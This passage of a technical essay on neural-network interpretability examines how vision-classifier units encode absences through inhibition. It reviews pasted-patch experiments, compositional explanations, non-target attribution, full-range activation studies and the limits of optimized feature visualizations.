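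A possible fix is to describe the earlier layer by its features instead of its neurons, using a sparse autoencoder. In the three-neuron example, the contributions of 6 and −6 would merge into a single contribution of 0, and the false tension would disappear. But the effective weights between features can contain interference too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose results they ask readers to treat as preliminary.

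Their first model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to copy each feature to its own output. Only the weight from a feature to its own copy serves the task. The other weights are side effects of the compression, and many are negative, which does little harm because a ReLU follows. If a researcher minimized one of these outputs, the optimizer would find the features with negative weights to it. The result would be clear and repeatable for that network, but it would only show a side effect of the compression.

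Training the model again from a different random start can help show whether an inhibitor is useful or a by-product of interference. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. For a vision model, a researcher could train a second copy, find the matching unit, and see whether the same pattern lies at its negative end. This takes a lot of compute, and an inhibitor that appeared in both copies could still be a by-product if the training data led to the same arrangement in both.

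Another of their models, which bears directly on the lowest images, has two sets of 100 features, and only features from one set are ever present at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Since features from different sets never occur together, a strong negative weight between them does not hurt the network's performance. The input that lowers such an output most would come from the other set, even though the output never needs protection from it.

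Throwing out small weights doesn't reliably remove interference, because useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size in a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task than copying. A sounder test is to delete one weight and measure how much worse the network performs. That is too slow for every pair of features in a large model, but someone studying a single unit could run it on the few strongest inhibitors. An inhibitor whose weight can be deleted without hurting performance may still suppress the unit reliably, because an accidental negative weight lowers z just as much as a useful one of the same size.

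## Testing whether a pattern suppresses the unit

An optimized image or a low-scoring photograph only suggests what suppresses a unit. To test this, a researcher can add the pattern to an image that activates the unit and check whether the activation falls. Hesse and colleagues built *What is Missing?* around this test. It seems to be the only systematic study of the question in ordinary image classifiers, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

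### What counts as an encoded absence

Their definition compares two versions of the same image x, one with a concept and one without it. A unit encodes the absence of the concept in the context of x if

z(x with the concept) < z(x without the concept)

A concept here is any family of input patterns that have the same effect on the unit. It doesn't need a name, though a name like "dog snouts" makes the result easier to understand.

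By this standard, nearly every unit encodes the absence of something, because a tiny decrease in activation in one context is enough, and about half of a typical unit's weights are negative. The size of the decrease and the range of images in which it occurs are more informative than whether it occurs at all.

A network can build such a unit by giving it a negative weight on an earlier unit that detects the concept, along with a positive contribution to its input. Without the positive contribution, the unit would output 0 after ReLU whether or not the concept was present. Suppose a unit computes z = 2s − 3p, where s is the response of an Irish setter fur detector and p is the response of a spaniel ear detector. For setter fur without spaniel ears, with s = 3 and p = 0, z is 6 and the unit fires. When spaniel ears are also present, with s = 3 and p = 2, z is 0 and it does not fire.

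The positive drive can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a positive bias. A unit with z = 4 − 3p outputs 4 on any image without spaniel ears, even a blank one. In some networks, a concept can suppress a unit without a negative weight, because the network rescales the units in a layer against each other. If two units both have a value of 4 and the network divides each by their sum, both become 0.5. A concept that raises only one of them to 12 before the division lowers the other's result to 0.25.

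If the unit's nonlinearity passes negative values, as tanh does, the network might signal a concept's presence by making the unit negative. The minimized image would then show what the unit detects, not a concept whose absence it encodes. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave such cases to future work. Inserting the concept can't distinguish the two cases, because the unit's value falls in both. A researcher would have to look at how later layers use the unit.

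### Two small networks with known answers

The researchers first tried their methods on two networks simple enough to understand completely. One imitates the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of motion vision in insects. Certain neurons in the fruit fly respond to rightward motion and are less active during leftward motion. An approaching predator grows larger in the fly's view, which creates motion in both directions at once. Subtracting the response to one direction from the response to the other therefore distinguishes sideways movement from an approach.

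Hesse and colleagues set the weights of this network by hand. Its input is two consecutive video frames. The first layer has a detector for left-to-right motion and another for right-to-left motion, each followed by a ReLU. One output subtracts the detectors, with weights of 1 and −1, and the other averages them, with weights of 0.5 each. If a detector gives 1 for its own direction and 0 otherwise, the outputs are:

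| Motion in the frames | Subtracting output | Averaging output |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both directions | 0 | 1 |
| Right to left | −1 | 0.5 |

The patch that most activates the subtracting output shows left-to-right motion. Someone who saw only that patch would think the output simply detects left-to-right motion and wouldn't expect it to stay inactive when right-to-left motion is also present. The patch with the lowest activation shows right-to-left motion, which is the pattern that inhibits the output. For the averaging output, the lowest activation is 0, so nothing in the data inhibits it. A unit's lowest-activating image therefore doesn't always contain a pattern that inhibits the unit.

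For the other network, the researchers trained a classifier on 20,000 artificial images to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image also has 8 to 12 pixels that mix red and blue. Training sometimes failed, so they trained the network five times and analysed the best run. In that run, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. Maximizing this output finds the red-blue pixels, which are irrelevant to the classes, while minimizing it finds the green pixel.

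Unexpectedly, red and blue pixels lower the output for "green pixel", although the two classes contain equal numbers of them. The network has no bias terms, so on an image without green, only the red and blue pixels can push this output below zero. This is probably why they lower it, acting as a threshold. A minimized image can therefore show an inhibitor that the network depends on, even though the inhibitor carries no information about the classes.

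### Pasting patches into photographs

The main experiment used three ImageNet classifiers. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer. For each unit in the final layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues did the following:

1. They found the 100 validation photographs with the highest values for the unit.
2. They slid a window of 48 by 48 pixels across photographs in steps of 16 pixels and kept the eight patches with the lowest values.
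3. They pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs.
4. They measured the unit again.

The controls were random patches, which create the same kind of abrupt edge when pasted, and the patches that activated the unit most. The table gives the average over all units.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
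| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch lowered the value by about a tenth, while a least-activating patch lowered it by two thirds or more. The patch covers less than 5 percent of the picture at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels. Larger patches had larger effects. With 64-pixel patches, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, compared with 2.41 for random patches of the same size.

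The patches were cut from real photographs, so the experiment supports using low-scoring dataset examples to find what suppresses a unit. The paper presents minimization as a way to make images, but this experiment does not show whether synthesized images would suppress units as strongly.

A patch can also cause this drop without changing the unit's response elsewhere, because the measurement averages the unit's signed values over the grid. On a grid with four places, for example, a photograph might give 8, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 3. If a patch in the last place changes its value to −7, the average falls to 1. After ReLU, the average falls only to 2.75, and the 8 is unchanged. The researchers chose the patches because the unit's value on them was low, so low values at the patch itself are expected. The patch still lowers the unit's average in a strongly activating photograph, but the test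 doesn't distinguish a patch that suppresses the unit's response to the main object from one that only produces a very negative value at its own location. Comparing the averages after ReLU would help.

For ResNet-50, the values come from the last convolution, before the block adds its input back. The final ReLU acts on the sum, so the effect on what the classifier receives could be larger or smaller than the effect shown in the table.

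The result for ViT-B/16 is much weaker evidence. A Vision Transformer keeps one vector, called a token, for each square of the image, plus an extra token that feeds the classifier. The extra token hardly responded to pasted patches, so Hesse and colleagues took the minimum over the tokens. That minimum may come from one of the nine squares the patch covers, out of 196. They also chose the 100 photographs because their minimum was high, so almost any change is likely to lower it, and even the most activating patches did. The least activating patches lowered it by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for random ones.

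The researchers also found that least-activating and random patches gave significantly different values for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. They conclude that most units encode absences. But a significant difference can be small, and the lowest of so many patches should differ from random ones anyway.

In ResNet-50, the effect varied with depth. At the end of the first group of layers, least-activating patches left an average of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for random patches. In the middle groups the drop was proportionally much smaller, from 0.45 to 0.38 in one and from 0.24 to 0.18 in the other. Hesse and colleagues speculate that the middle layers mostly build features out of what is present, while the last layers use absences to settle the prediction. They also point out that the connections that skip blocks could carry inhibition past the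 places where they measured.

The experiment lacks a control using patches that strongly lower some other unit. If those patches lowered a unit nearly as much as its own patches do, many "encoded absences" would be general suppressors that lower many units in a deep layer at once.

### Are pasted patches too unnatural?

A unit's activation could fall because a beach photograph with a square of fur in the corner is unlike anything in the training data. The controls mostly rule this out. Random patches look equally strange but barely change the activation, and the most activating patches raise it in the convolutional networks.

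Nobody can change just one concept in a photograph. Removing a dog's snout means putting something in its place, which can also excite or inhibit the unit. Hesse and colleagues therefore compared pasted patches with cleaner changes in two cases where they controlled how the images were made. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered the "no green pixel" output from 0.22 to −0.11, and pasting a patch lowered it to the same value. For a skin-lesion classifier, described below, the output for malignant lesions fell from −0.06 to −0.73 with the cleaner change and to −0.98 with a pasted patch.

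The agreement is reassuring, but these are favourable cases. The cleaner change in the skin-lesion data was the insertion of a coloured patch, so pasting closely resembles how those images were made. Real photographs don't show a Leonberger's face as an isolated square. An image generator could add a whole second dog to the scene, and the authors suggest work of this kind as a next step.

### From the unit to the prediction

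A unit's activation can fall without changing the network's prediction. To test whether patches that suppress a unit also change the prediction, Hesse and colleagues took every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the channel that mattered most for the prediction, and pasted that channel's eight least-activating patches along the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches.

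Most of that effect comes from evidence for other classes, not from inhibition. A patch that lowers a Border Collie channel may show another breed of dog, and eight such patches are good evidence for that breed. The researchers therefore repeated the test without letting any unit rise above its value for the original photograph, so the patches could only suppress. The prediction then changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches.

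Suppression changed the answer in about 5 percent more photographs than the control did. The researchers consider this estimate conservative because they chose the patches for a single channel. But eight patches can cover more than a third of the picture, which is far more inhibition than most photographs contain.

### Rival classes at the negative end

In InceptionV1's late layer mixed5a, Hamblin and colleagues saw no clear relation between a unit's highest and lowest images. Hesse and colleagues report a relation in the last layer of ResNet-50, at least for channels that matter to a particular class. Such a channel often has patches from a closely related class at its negative end. For example, the least-activating patches for a channel important to the Border Collie class show Leonbergers, a large long-haired breed.

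This fits the idea that inhibition keeps a unit from firing by mistake. A Leonberger shares fur, ears and a snout with a Border Collie, so the network has more excitation to cancel when it sees a Leonberger than when it sees a car.

To find the examples, the researchers used attribution to measure how much each channel contributed to each class, and counted a channel as important if it supplied at least 5 percent of the total positive attribution. They took the most activating patches from photographs of that class and the least activating patches from the whole validation set. From eight candidates at each end, they hand-picked three patches that seemed to show a single concept.

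Hand-picking the patches makes the ends look more uniform than they are. For two of the three published channels, the paper also shows all eight of the lowest patches, which contain several unrelated concepts. The researchers interpret this as polysemanticity, which adds to the description of a channel without undermining the finding. But the mixture weakens the claim that the negative end corresponds to one rival, because a viewer can pick the related class from the group.

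They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, given how many pairs of classes ImageNet allows. This argument is weaker for dogs, because about 120 of the thousand classes are dog breeds, so eight photographs chosen at random would include at least one dog about 64 percent of the time. A match with one particular similar breed is much less likely, but they don't count how often that happened. As a check, they ran the chosen patches through ResNet-50 itself. In each of the three groups, at least one patch received a related label, such as "German shepherd" for one channel and "squirrel monkey" for another.

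A stronger test would measure, for every important channel, how closely the classes of its lowest patches are related to the channel's own class, and compare the result with that for the lowest patches of unrelated channels. Until someone does this, the rival-class pattern is a plausible hypothesis illustrated by three good examples.

### "And not" doesn't mean suppression

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for logical formulas that match where a unit is active. One formula for a unit in a scene classifier was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which sounds like a claim that blue suppresses the unit.

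Their procedure uses photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, parts and colours. For each unit, it marks the places where the activation is in the top 0.5 percent and compares them with the labelled areas. The search starts with single labels and combines them into formulas with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. A formula's score is its intersection over union (IoU) with the marked places, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers.

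Allowing up to ten terms in each formula raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and found that 88 had formulas that made sense as a combination, and 10 of those had the form "A and not B".

The method can't distinguish a concept that suppresses the unit from one that fails to excite it, because it counts any activation below the top 0.5 percent as inactive, whether it is −11 or 0. Suppose photographs contain 200 squares of water, 100 of them blue, and the unit is strongly active in 80 of the other 100. "Water" has an IoU of 80/200 = 0.4, and "water AND NOT blue" has 80/100 = 0.8. These scores are the same whether blue has a negative weight or the unit responds to green water and ignores blue.

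Hesse and colleagues pasted patches with the "not" concepts into photographs, testing only units for which the method had found such a concept. The VGG19 average was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units. For ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. So these concepts don't suppress the units any more than a random patch does.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because "water AND NOT blue" describes the water itself and doesn't predict that a blue square in the corner will affect a pond in the middle. Mu and Andreas also warned against treating their formulas as causal proof. In their experiment, they turned the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, and several classifiers changed their answer to "grotto". The edit could have worked by removing the non-blue water that excited the unit, without any inhibition.

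*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gets its concept areas from models instead of human labellers, which allows a wider choice of concepts. It still computes "and not" by combining areas, so its formulas would need an insertion test too.

### Attribution for a class that isn't in the picture

Attribution usually starts with a photograph and its class, and highlights the parts of the photograph that raised or lowered that class's score. It can't highlight a pattern the photograph doesn't contain. If the score for "Irish setter" depends on the absence of spaniel ears, attribution on photographs of Irish setters will usually miss this, because few of them contain spaniel ears.

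Hesse and colleagues propose non-target attribution as a remedy. They still compute the attribution for "Irish setter", but on photographs of other things. On a photograph of a spaniel, the ears should get a negative attribution for "Irish setter". They use Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a series of images between a blank input and the photograph and multiplies the result by the photograph's pixel values.

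*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) presents a method closely related to non-target attribution. It computes attributions for several classes on the same photograph and compares them, so that regions relevant to every class stand out less. The calculations overlap, but this method is meant to give a sharper explanation of one photograph's prediction, while non-target attribution is used to find things across many photographs that count against a class.

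With a thousand classes, computing every class's attribution on every photograph takes too much computation, but minimization can shorten the search. For each channel in the last layer of ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took the ten photographs that contained its least-activating patches and computed attributions only on those. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 on ten random photographs. The figure for random photographs is high, and some of it is probably noise in the method. A negative attribution therefore shows only that the channel may encode the absence of a pattern, and inserting the pattern is the way to confirm it.

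### A classifier that relied on a missing sticker

In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, many photographs of benign lesions contain a colourful patch beside the lesion, and a classifier can learn to rely on the patch instead of the skin. To create an extreme version of this bias, Hesse and colleagues balanced the data, with 1,168 photographs for training, and added an artificial patch to every benign photograph and to no malignant one.

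A known remedy is to penalize the network during training for any attribution that falls inside the patch. The usual penalty applies only to the correct class, which here is always "benign" because only benign photographs have patches. The classifier also has a "malignant" output, which the patch can still inhibit. Suppose a malignant lesion without a patch scores 1 for benign and 2 for malignant. If adding a patch leaves the benign score at 1 and lowers the malignant score to −1, the answer changes to benign, and the penalty on the benign output does not prevent this.

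The researchers added a second penalty, on the attribution for "malignant" inside the patches. They then tested the classifiers on photographs without patches and on photographs with the bias inverted, where only malignant lesions had patches. The table shows accuracies averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Bias as in training | No patches | Bias inverted | Malignant lesions with a patch |
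|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the correct class | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on both classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, the classifier hardly used the lesion. The usual penalty seemed to fix this when there were no patches, but the inverted test showed that the classifier still treated a patch as evidence against malignancy. It recognized only 17 percent of malignant lesions with a patch. An explanation of a malignant photograph from the training data couldn't have revealed this, since none of those photographs contained a patch.

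With both penalties, accuracy on photographs without patches was 0.81, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias, but the inverted test suggests that they removed only part of it. Accuracy on that test was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give, and the classifier recognized 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch but 43 percent of those with one. The paper doesn't give the unbiased network's accuracy on the inverted photographs, so it's unclear how much of the gap even an unbiased network would show.

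The researchers also chose the penalty strengths by accuracy on unbiased photographs, which someone with a biased collection may not have. The comparison between the penalties is still fair, because both were treated the same way and the single penalty had double weight to make up for the missing one.

Two variations of the experiment gave the same ranking. When only half of the training photographs followed the bias, accuracy on the inverted photographs was 0.41 with no penalty, 0.46 with the usual penalty alone and 0.64 with both penalties. A Vision Transformer trained on the fully biased data scored 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so nearly all of its improvement came from the usual penalty.

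## Extreme images against the unit's ordinary range

The patches that Hesse and colleagues pasted into photographs came from the very bottom of each unit's range, and an optimizer can push a unit lower than any photograph does. Nearly all the images a network receives produce activations between the two extremes. An extreme image is a reliable guide to a unit only if the unit responds to similar things at those intermediate activations.

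### One unit in six steps

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that a genuine example can still mislead, because it may show only one facet of what a unit responds to. Optimization generally gives one image with an extremely positive activation and, with some creativity, one with a very negative activation. Photographs can produce activations anywhere in the unit's range.

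They illustrate this with a single unit of InceptionV1, number 492 of the layer mixed4a. *Feature Visualization* labels six kinds of image for it, listed here from the lowest activation to the highest:

1. the negative optimized image
2. the photographs with the minimum activation
3. photographs with slightly negative activations
4. photographs with slightly positive activations
5. the photographs with the maximum activation
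6. the positive optimized image

The activation rises at every step, but the image source also changes from synthesis to photographs and back. If the first two kinds of image look different, the reason could be the synthesized images' lower activation or the way the optimizer generates them.

The labels "slightly negative" and "slightly positive" describe distance from zero, which isn't the middle of every unit's range. Curve detector 379 is above zero in only 11 percent of cases, so both groups would come from around the 89th percentile, and nothing would represent the long stretch between there and the minimum.

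### A small top group and a large remainder

A unit's extreme images can matter less than they seem to. Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit is above zero on 101,000 of a million photographs. It averages 15 standard deviations above zero on 1,000 of these and 2.5 on the other 100,000.

| Group | Images | Average activation | Total activation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 | 5.7% |
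| Others above zero | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250,000 | 94.3% |

Each top image activates the unit six times as strongly as the others do, but there are a hundred times as many others, so they supply 94 percent of the unit's total output. If the top images all show snow and the others mostly show dogs, "snow" accurately describes the top group but is wrong for the others. A researcher who looked only at the nine highest photographs, or at an optimized image, would have no reason to suspect this.

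Total activation is only a rough measure of influence, however. If a later unit receives this one's activation through a weight of 0.1, a top image contributes 1.5 to it and an ordinary one contributes 0.25. A contribution of 0.25 may settle a close decision, but 1.5 will change many more decisions. Finding out how much the weaker responses matter requires removing them and measuring how the network's output changes.

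### A unit that changes gradually

Some units behave consistently across their whole range. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues studied unit 379 partly because a neuron can also respond weakly to a second class of stimulus that the extreme image doesn't show. They wanted to know how often the unit fires, how often it fires strongly, and whether it is strongly inhibited or close to firing when it isn't active.

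The images Cammarata sorted by hand included imperfect curves, which were roughly the right kind but had a defect, such as being too flat. Good curves gave the highest activations, imperfect curves gave weaker positive ones, unrelated images gave activations near zero, and opposing curves gave the lowest.

For this unit, the extreme images predict the middle of the range fairly well. Someone who had seen only the highest and lowest images could guess that a flattened curve would fall somewhere between them. But this evidence comes from one labeller sorting images for one unit, in a family that researchers chose because it seemed unusually easy to understand.

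### Removing a channel from ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much each part of the range matters across a whole network. For every channel of ResNet-50, they did the following:

1. They replaced the channel's output with 0 and ran the ImageNet validation photographs through the network.
2. For each photograph, they recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed, each as a fraction of the network's total, and averaged the two into one number, the channel's impact on that photograph.
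3. They ranked the photographs by the channel's average activation and added up the sizes of the impacts from the top down.

If every photograph mattered equally, the top 10 percent would account for 10 percent of the impact. The table gives the measured shares for the first convolution, the last group of layers and the whole network. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the share of total activation that the top photographs would account for if activations followed an exponential distribution.

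| Top photographs | First convolution | Last group of layers | All channels | Exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 0.27% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 9.8% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 33% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 85% |

If a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, the top fraction β of images supplies β(1 − ln β) of the total. For the top 1 percent this is 5.6 percent, almost the same as in the invented example. The close match with the column for all channels is partly luck, since that column averages over layers that behave differently, but it suggests the result needs no special explanation. A unit whose activations become steadily rarer as they grow, as Goh and colleagues found in CLIP, will have most of its total activation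 outside its top images.

The first and second rows correspond to real methods. MILAN, an automatic labelling method, describes a unit from its 15 highest-activating images, and CLIP-Dissect, another such method, uses 100. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) presents an older method that averages at most 100 crops, all with at least 70 percent of the neuron's maximum activation. The crops come from a set of 1.2 million photographs, so each neuron's average uses less than 0.01 percent of them.

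Oikarinen and Weng also show that channel 136 in ResNet-50's last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. CLIP-Dissect and the other earlier methods describe only the snow. Channel 140 responds to birds across its activation range, but the kind of bird varies with the activation level.

Their own method describes a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The description of channel 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. To test a description, they used a separate image-and-text model to estimate how likely each concept was to be in a new photograph, then combined these estimates with the weights to predict the unit's activation. For the last layer of channels in ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

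A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones disturbed the network's loss only about 7 percent less than replacing every activation with the unit's average. So describing the full range helps, but most of what these units do on ordinary photographs is still undescribed.

### Different concepts at different levels

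Mu and Andreas's logical formulas describe only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended this method by using k-means to sort a unit's activations into five ranges and searching for the formula of up to three concepts that best matched each range. Most of their results come from the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes.

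Unit 455 responds to streets, and the settings become more specific as its activation rises. Unit 368 responds to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges: a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. In ReLU networks, lower activations tended to match general things such as buildings or sky, and higher ones particular objects. Weaker responses often lay around the edges of the object that produced the strong ones, so some may come from the same detection spreading into its surroundings.

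La Rosa and colleagues then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85 percent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent when they looked only at the top range. Some increase is expected, because each unit now has five ranges in which this could happen. If each range had an independent 31 percent chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84 percent of units would do so in at least one. The lower ranges may therefore be no more likely than the top to mix unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that the judgments are subjective.

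To see whether the network uses the lower ranges, they masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how many predictions changed.

| Masked activations | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5 percent only | 12.9% |

They conclude that the full range affects decisions, and the first five rows support this. The last row also supports the opposing view, because masking one activation in 200 changed as many predictions as masking an entire lower range. Each extreme activation therefore matters far more than each ordinary one.

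### Optimized images take a different route

All of these studies used photographs. An optimized image raises a further problem because it may affect the rest of the network differently from any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on the last layer of InceptionV1, where every unit stands for a known class. For each class, they ran photographs and the optimized image through the network and used rank correlation to measure how similarly each layer responded to them. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

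The score was about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. An image optimized for "cat" resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizza or aeroplanes. The similarity increased in the last third.

An optimized image can have odd colours and textures that change the early layers' responses and still show the right object, so some mismatch with the responses to photographs is harmless. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but they point out that the mismatch extends to layers that respond to parts of objects. They tested only maximized images, made with the 2017 method. A newer method such as that of Görgün and colleagues should almost automatically do better on this test, because it matches a new image to the activations that photographs produce in earlier layers.

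A similar test is possible for minimized images, though no one seems to have run it. A researcher could compare each layer's response to the minimized image with its response to the photographs that lowered the unit's activation most. The similarity could be scaled so that 1 is the level between two of those photographs and 0 is the level between photographs chosen at random. If the score stayed near 0 across the layers, the minimized image would be lowering the unit's activation in a way that no photograph does.

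Geirhos and colleagues also show that a network's behavior beyond the values that photographs produce can be changed with little effect on its accuracy. To each of 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, they added a component with a strongly negative bias, so that it outputs zero on natural images and becomes active only when the unit's response exceeds anything they had observed on photographs. The network's accuracy didn't change, but the optimized images for all 512 units became nearly identical. In InceptionV1, they used a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from optimized images to make a unit's optimized image show whatever they chose. Accuracy fell from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

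These tricks prove that a unit can behave normally on every photograph while its optimized image shows something unrelated, though nobody expects ordinary training to produce them. The first trick doesn't depend on the sign, so it should also work for minimized images, with a component that stays inactive until the unit falls below its lowest natural value.

### Knowing both ends isn't enough

It might seem that showing the minimized image next to the maximized one would fix the problem, since the two ends together bracket the unit's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this gives no guarantee. Consider two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

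f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both f and g have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Someone who knows only these two extremes can't tell f from g. The safest guess for any other input is 0.5, which at x = 0.5 is off by almost 0.5 for both functions.

The theorem extends this to neural networks. For any rule that predicts a unit's value from its minimizing and maximizing inputs, some network fits those inputs exactly and makes the rule do no better than guessing the midpoint. No rule is even guaranteed to tell whether the unit's value on a new image is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Knowing that the unit always rises with its inputs doesn't help, as f and g show. Better predictions are guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. A small enough known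 limit on how fast the function can change does make it possible to tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

This worst case doesn't show that trained units behave like f and g. Unit 379 changes gradually from one end of its range to the other, but researchers know that because they looked at images from the middle. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore a network and form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

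### The case for extreme images

Optimized images are still better than photographs at showing what causes a unit to activate. *Feature Visualization* gives four examples from mixed4a, each captioned with two possible readings: "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?", "Clouds—or fluffiness?" and, for unit 492, "Buildings—or sky?" A photograph of a building usually contains sky, so more photographs of buildings, at any activation level, wouldn't settle which of the two activates the unit.

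Photographs from the middle of the range are even harder to interpret. The example unit from earlier sections has weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. Earlier outputs of 2, 0 and 0 give z = 3 − 1 = 2, and so do outputs of 6, 3 and 0, because 9 − 6 − 1 = 2. The first image contains a weak version of the exciting pattern, while the second contains a strong version and an inhibitor. Only strong excitation with little inhibition can produce values at the top of the range, so the images there have more in common.

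Weak responses may also be interference. Suppose a channel has a weight of 1 on a snow feature and, because of superposition, an accidental weight of 0.15 on a dog feature. Snow at a strength of 15 then produces an activation of 15, and a dog at the same strength produces 2.25. If later neurons cancel the 2.25, the channel functions as a snow detector, and its response to dogs is a side effect.

Sparse autoencoders offer some support for this view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that some features stay interpretable across their activation range and that neurons with several meanings can be split into separate features. If a neuron's weak responses become orderly when the layer is described by directions, the mixing of features in that neuron probably caused part of the disorder. The evidence is a set of selected examples from a report presented as early work.

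The measurements by Oikarinen and Weng don't settle the matter. The impact they measure is positive if the channel improves the prediction, but their totals ignore the sign. If removing a channel raises the loss slightly on half of the weakly activating photographs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the channel does nothing useful there on average, yet all of those photographs add to its total. Adding the impacts with their signs would reveal this kind of interference, but not the kind that other neurons cancel, because removing only one side of a cancelling pair also makes predictions worse.

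Which images to study depends on what the researcher wants to know. The extremes may be the cleanest evidence of which pattern the unit was trained to detect. To predict how deleting the unit will change the network's response to ordinary images, a researcher needs the unit's whole range of activations, including any interference, because the deletion removes that too.

### How to draw percentile exemplars

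Percentile exemplars are photographs taken from set positions across a unit's whole distribution. With 50,000 photographs, a researcher could draw them like this:

1. Decide what counts as the unit's value for one photograph, such as z at the centre of the grid, before the ReLU.
2. Run all the photographs through the network, store the values and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the positions in advance, for example the percentiles 0.1, 1, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 99 and 99.9.
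4. Around each position, take a band of 0.2 percentage points, which contains 100 photographs, and draw nine of them at random.
5. Crop each photograph to the part that can affect the unit, and print its z beside it.
6. Mark the percentile at which z crosses zero, and place the optimized images outside the row with their own values.

Choosing the positions first and drawing photographs at random stops a researcher from picking the nine that best fit a favourite explanation. If the researcher records the unit's activation at its highest point in each photograph instead of at a fixed place, even the low percentiles will show each photograph's best match, and the negative side will look weaker than it is.

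A row of percentiles can miss rare, extreme activations. In the invented example, the top group is 0.1 percent of the million photographs, so the nine percentiles from 10 to 90 would miss it entirely. That is why the row also includes positions 0.1, 1, 99 and 99.9. The equal-width bands that Goh and colleagues used for the Trump neuron avoid the problem, but they make rare activations look as common as ordinary ones.

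A third option is to draw photographs with probability proportional to the unit's output. In the invented example, about 6 draws in 100 would come from the top group and 94 from the rest, so the sample would reflect the output the unit passes on. The sample would contain no photographs from the negative side of a ReLU unit, because their output is zero. To study how inhibition affects the output, a researcher would add tense images, on which the unit would have fired without its inhibitors.

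It is useful to plot the ranked activations alongside any of these. Rafegas and colleagues plotted the 400 highest activations for neurons in each layer of the VGG-M network. Some neurons' activations stayed high across the list, while others' fell steeply after the first few images. When activations fall steeply, the top nine photographs represent very little of the neuron's other activity. The same plot for the 400 lowest pre-activation values would show whether the minimum is an outlier.

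### What the ReLU removes from the record

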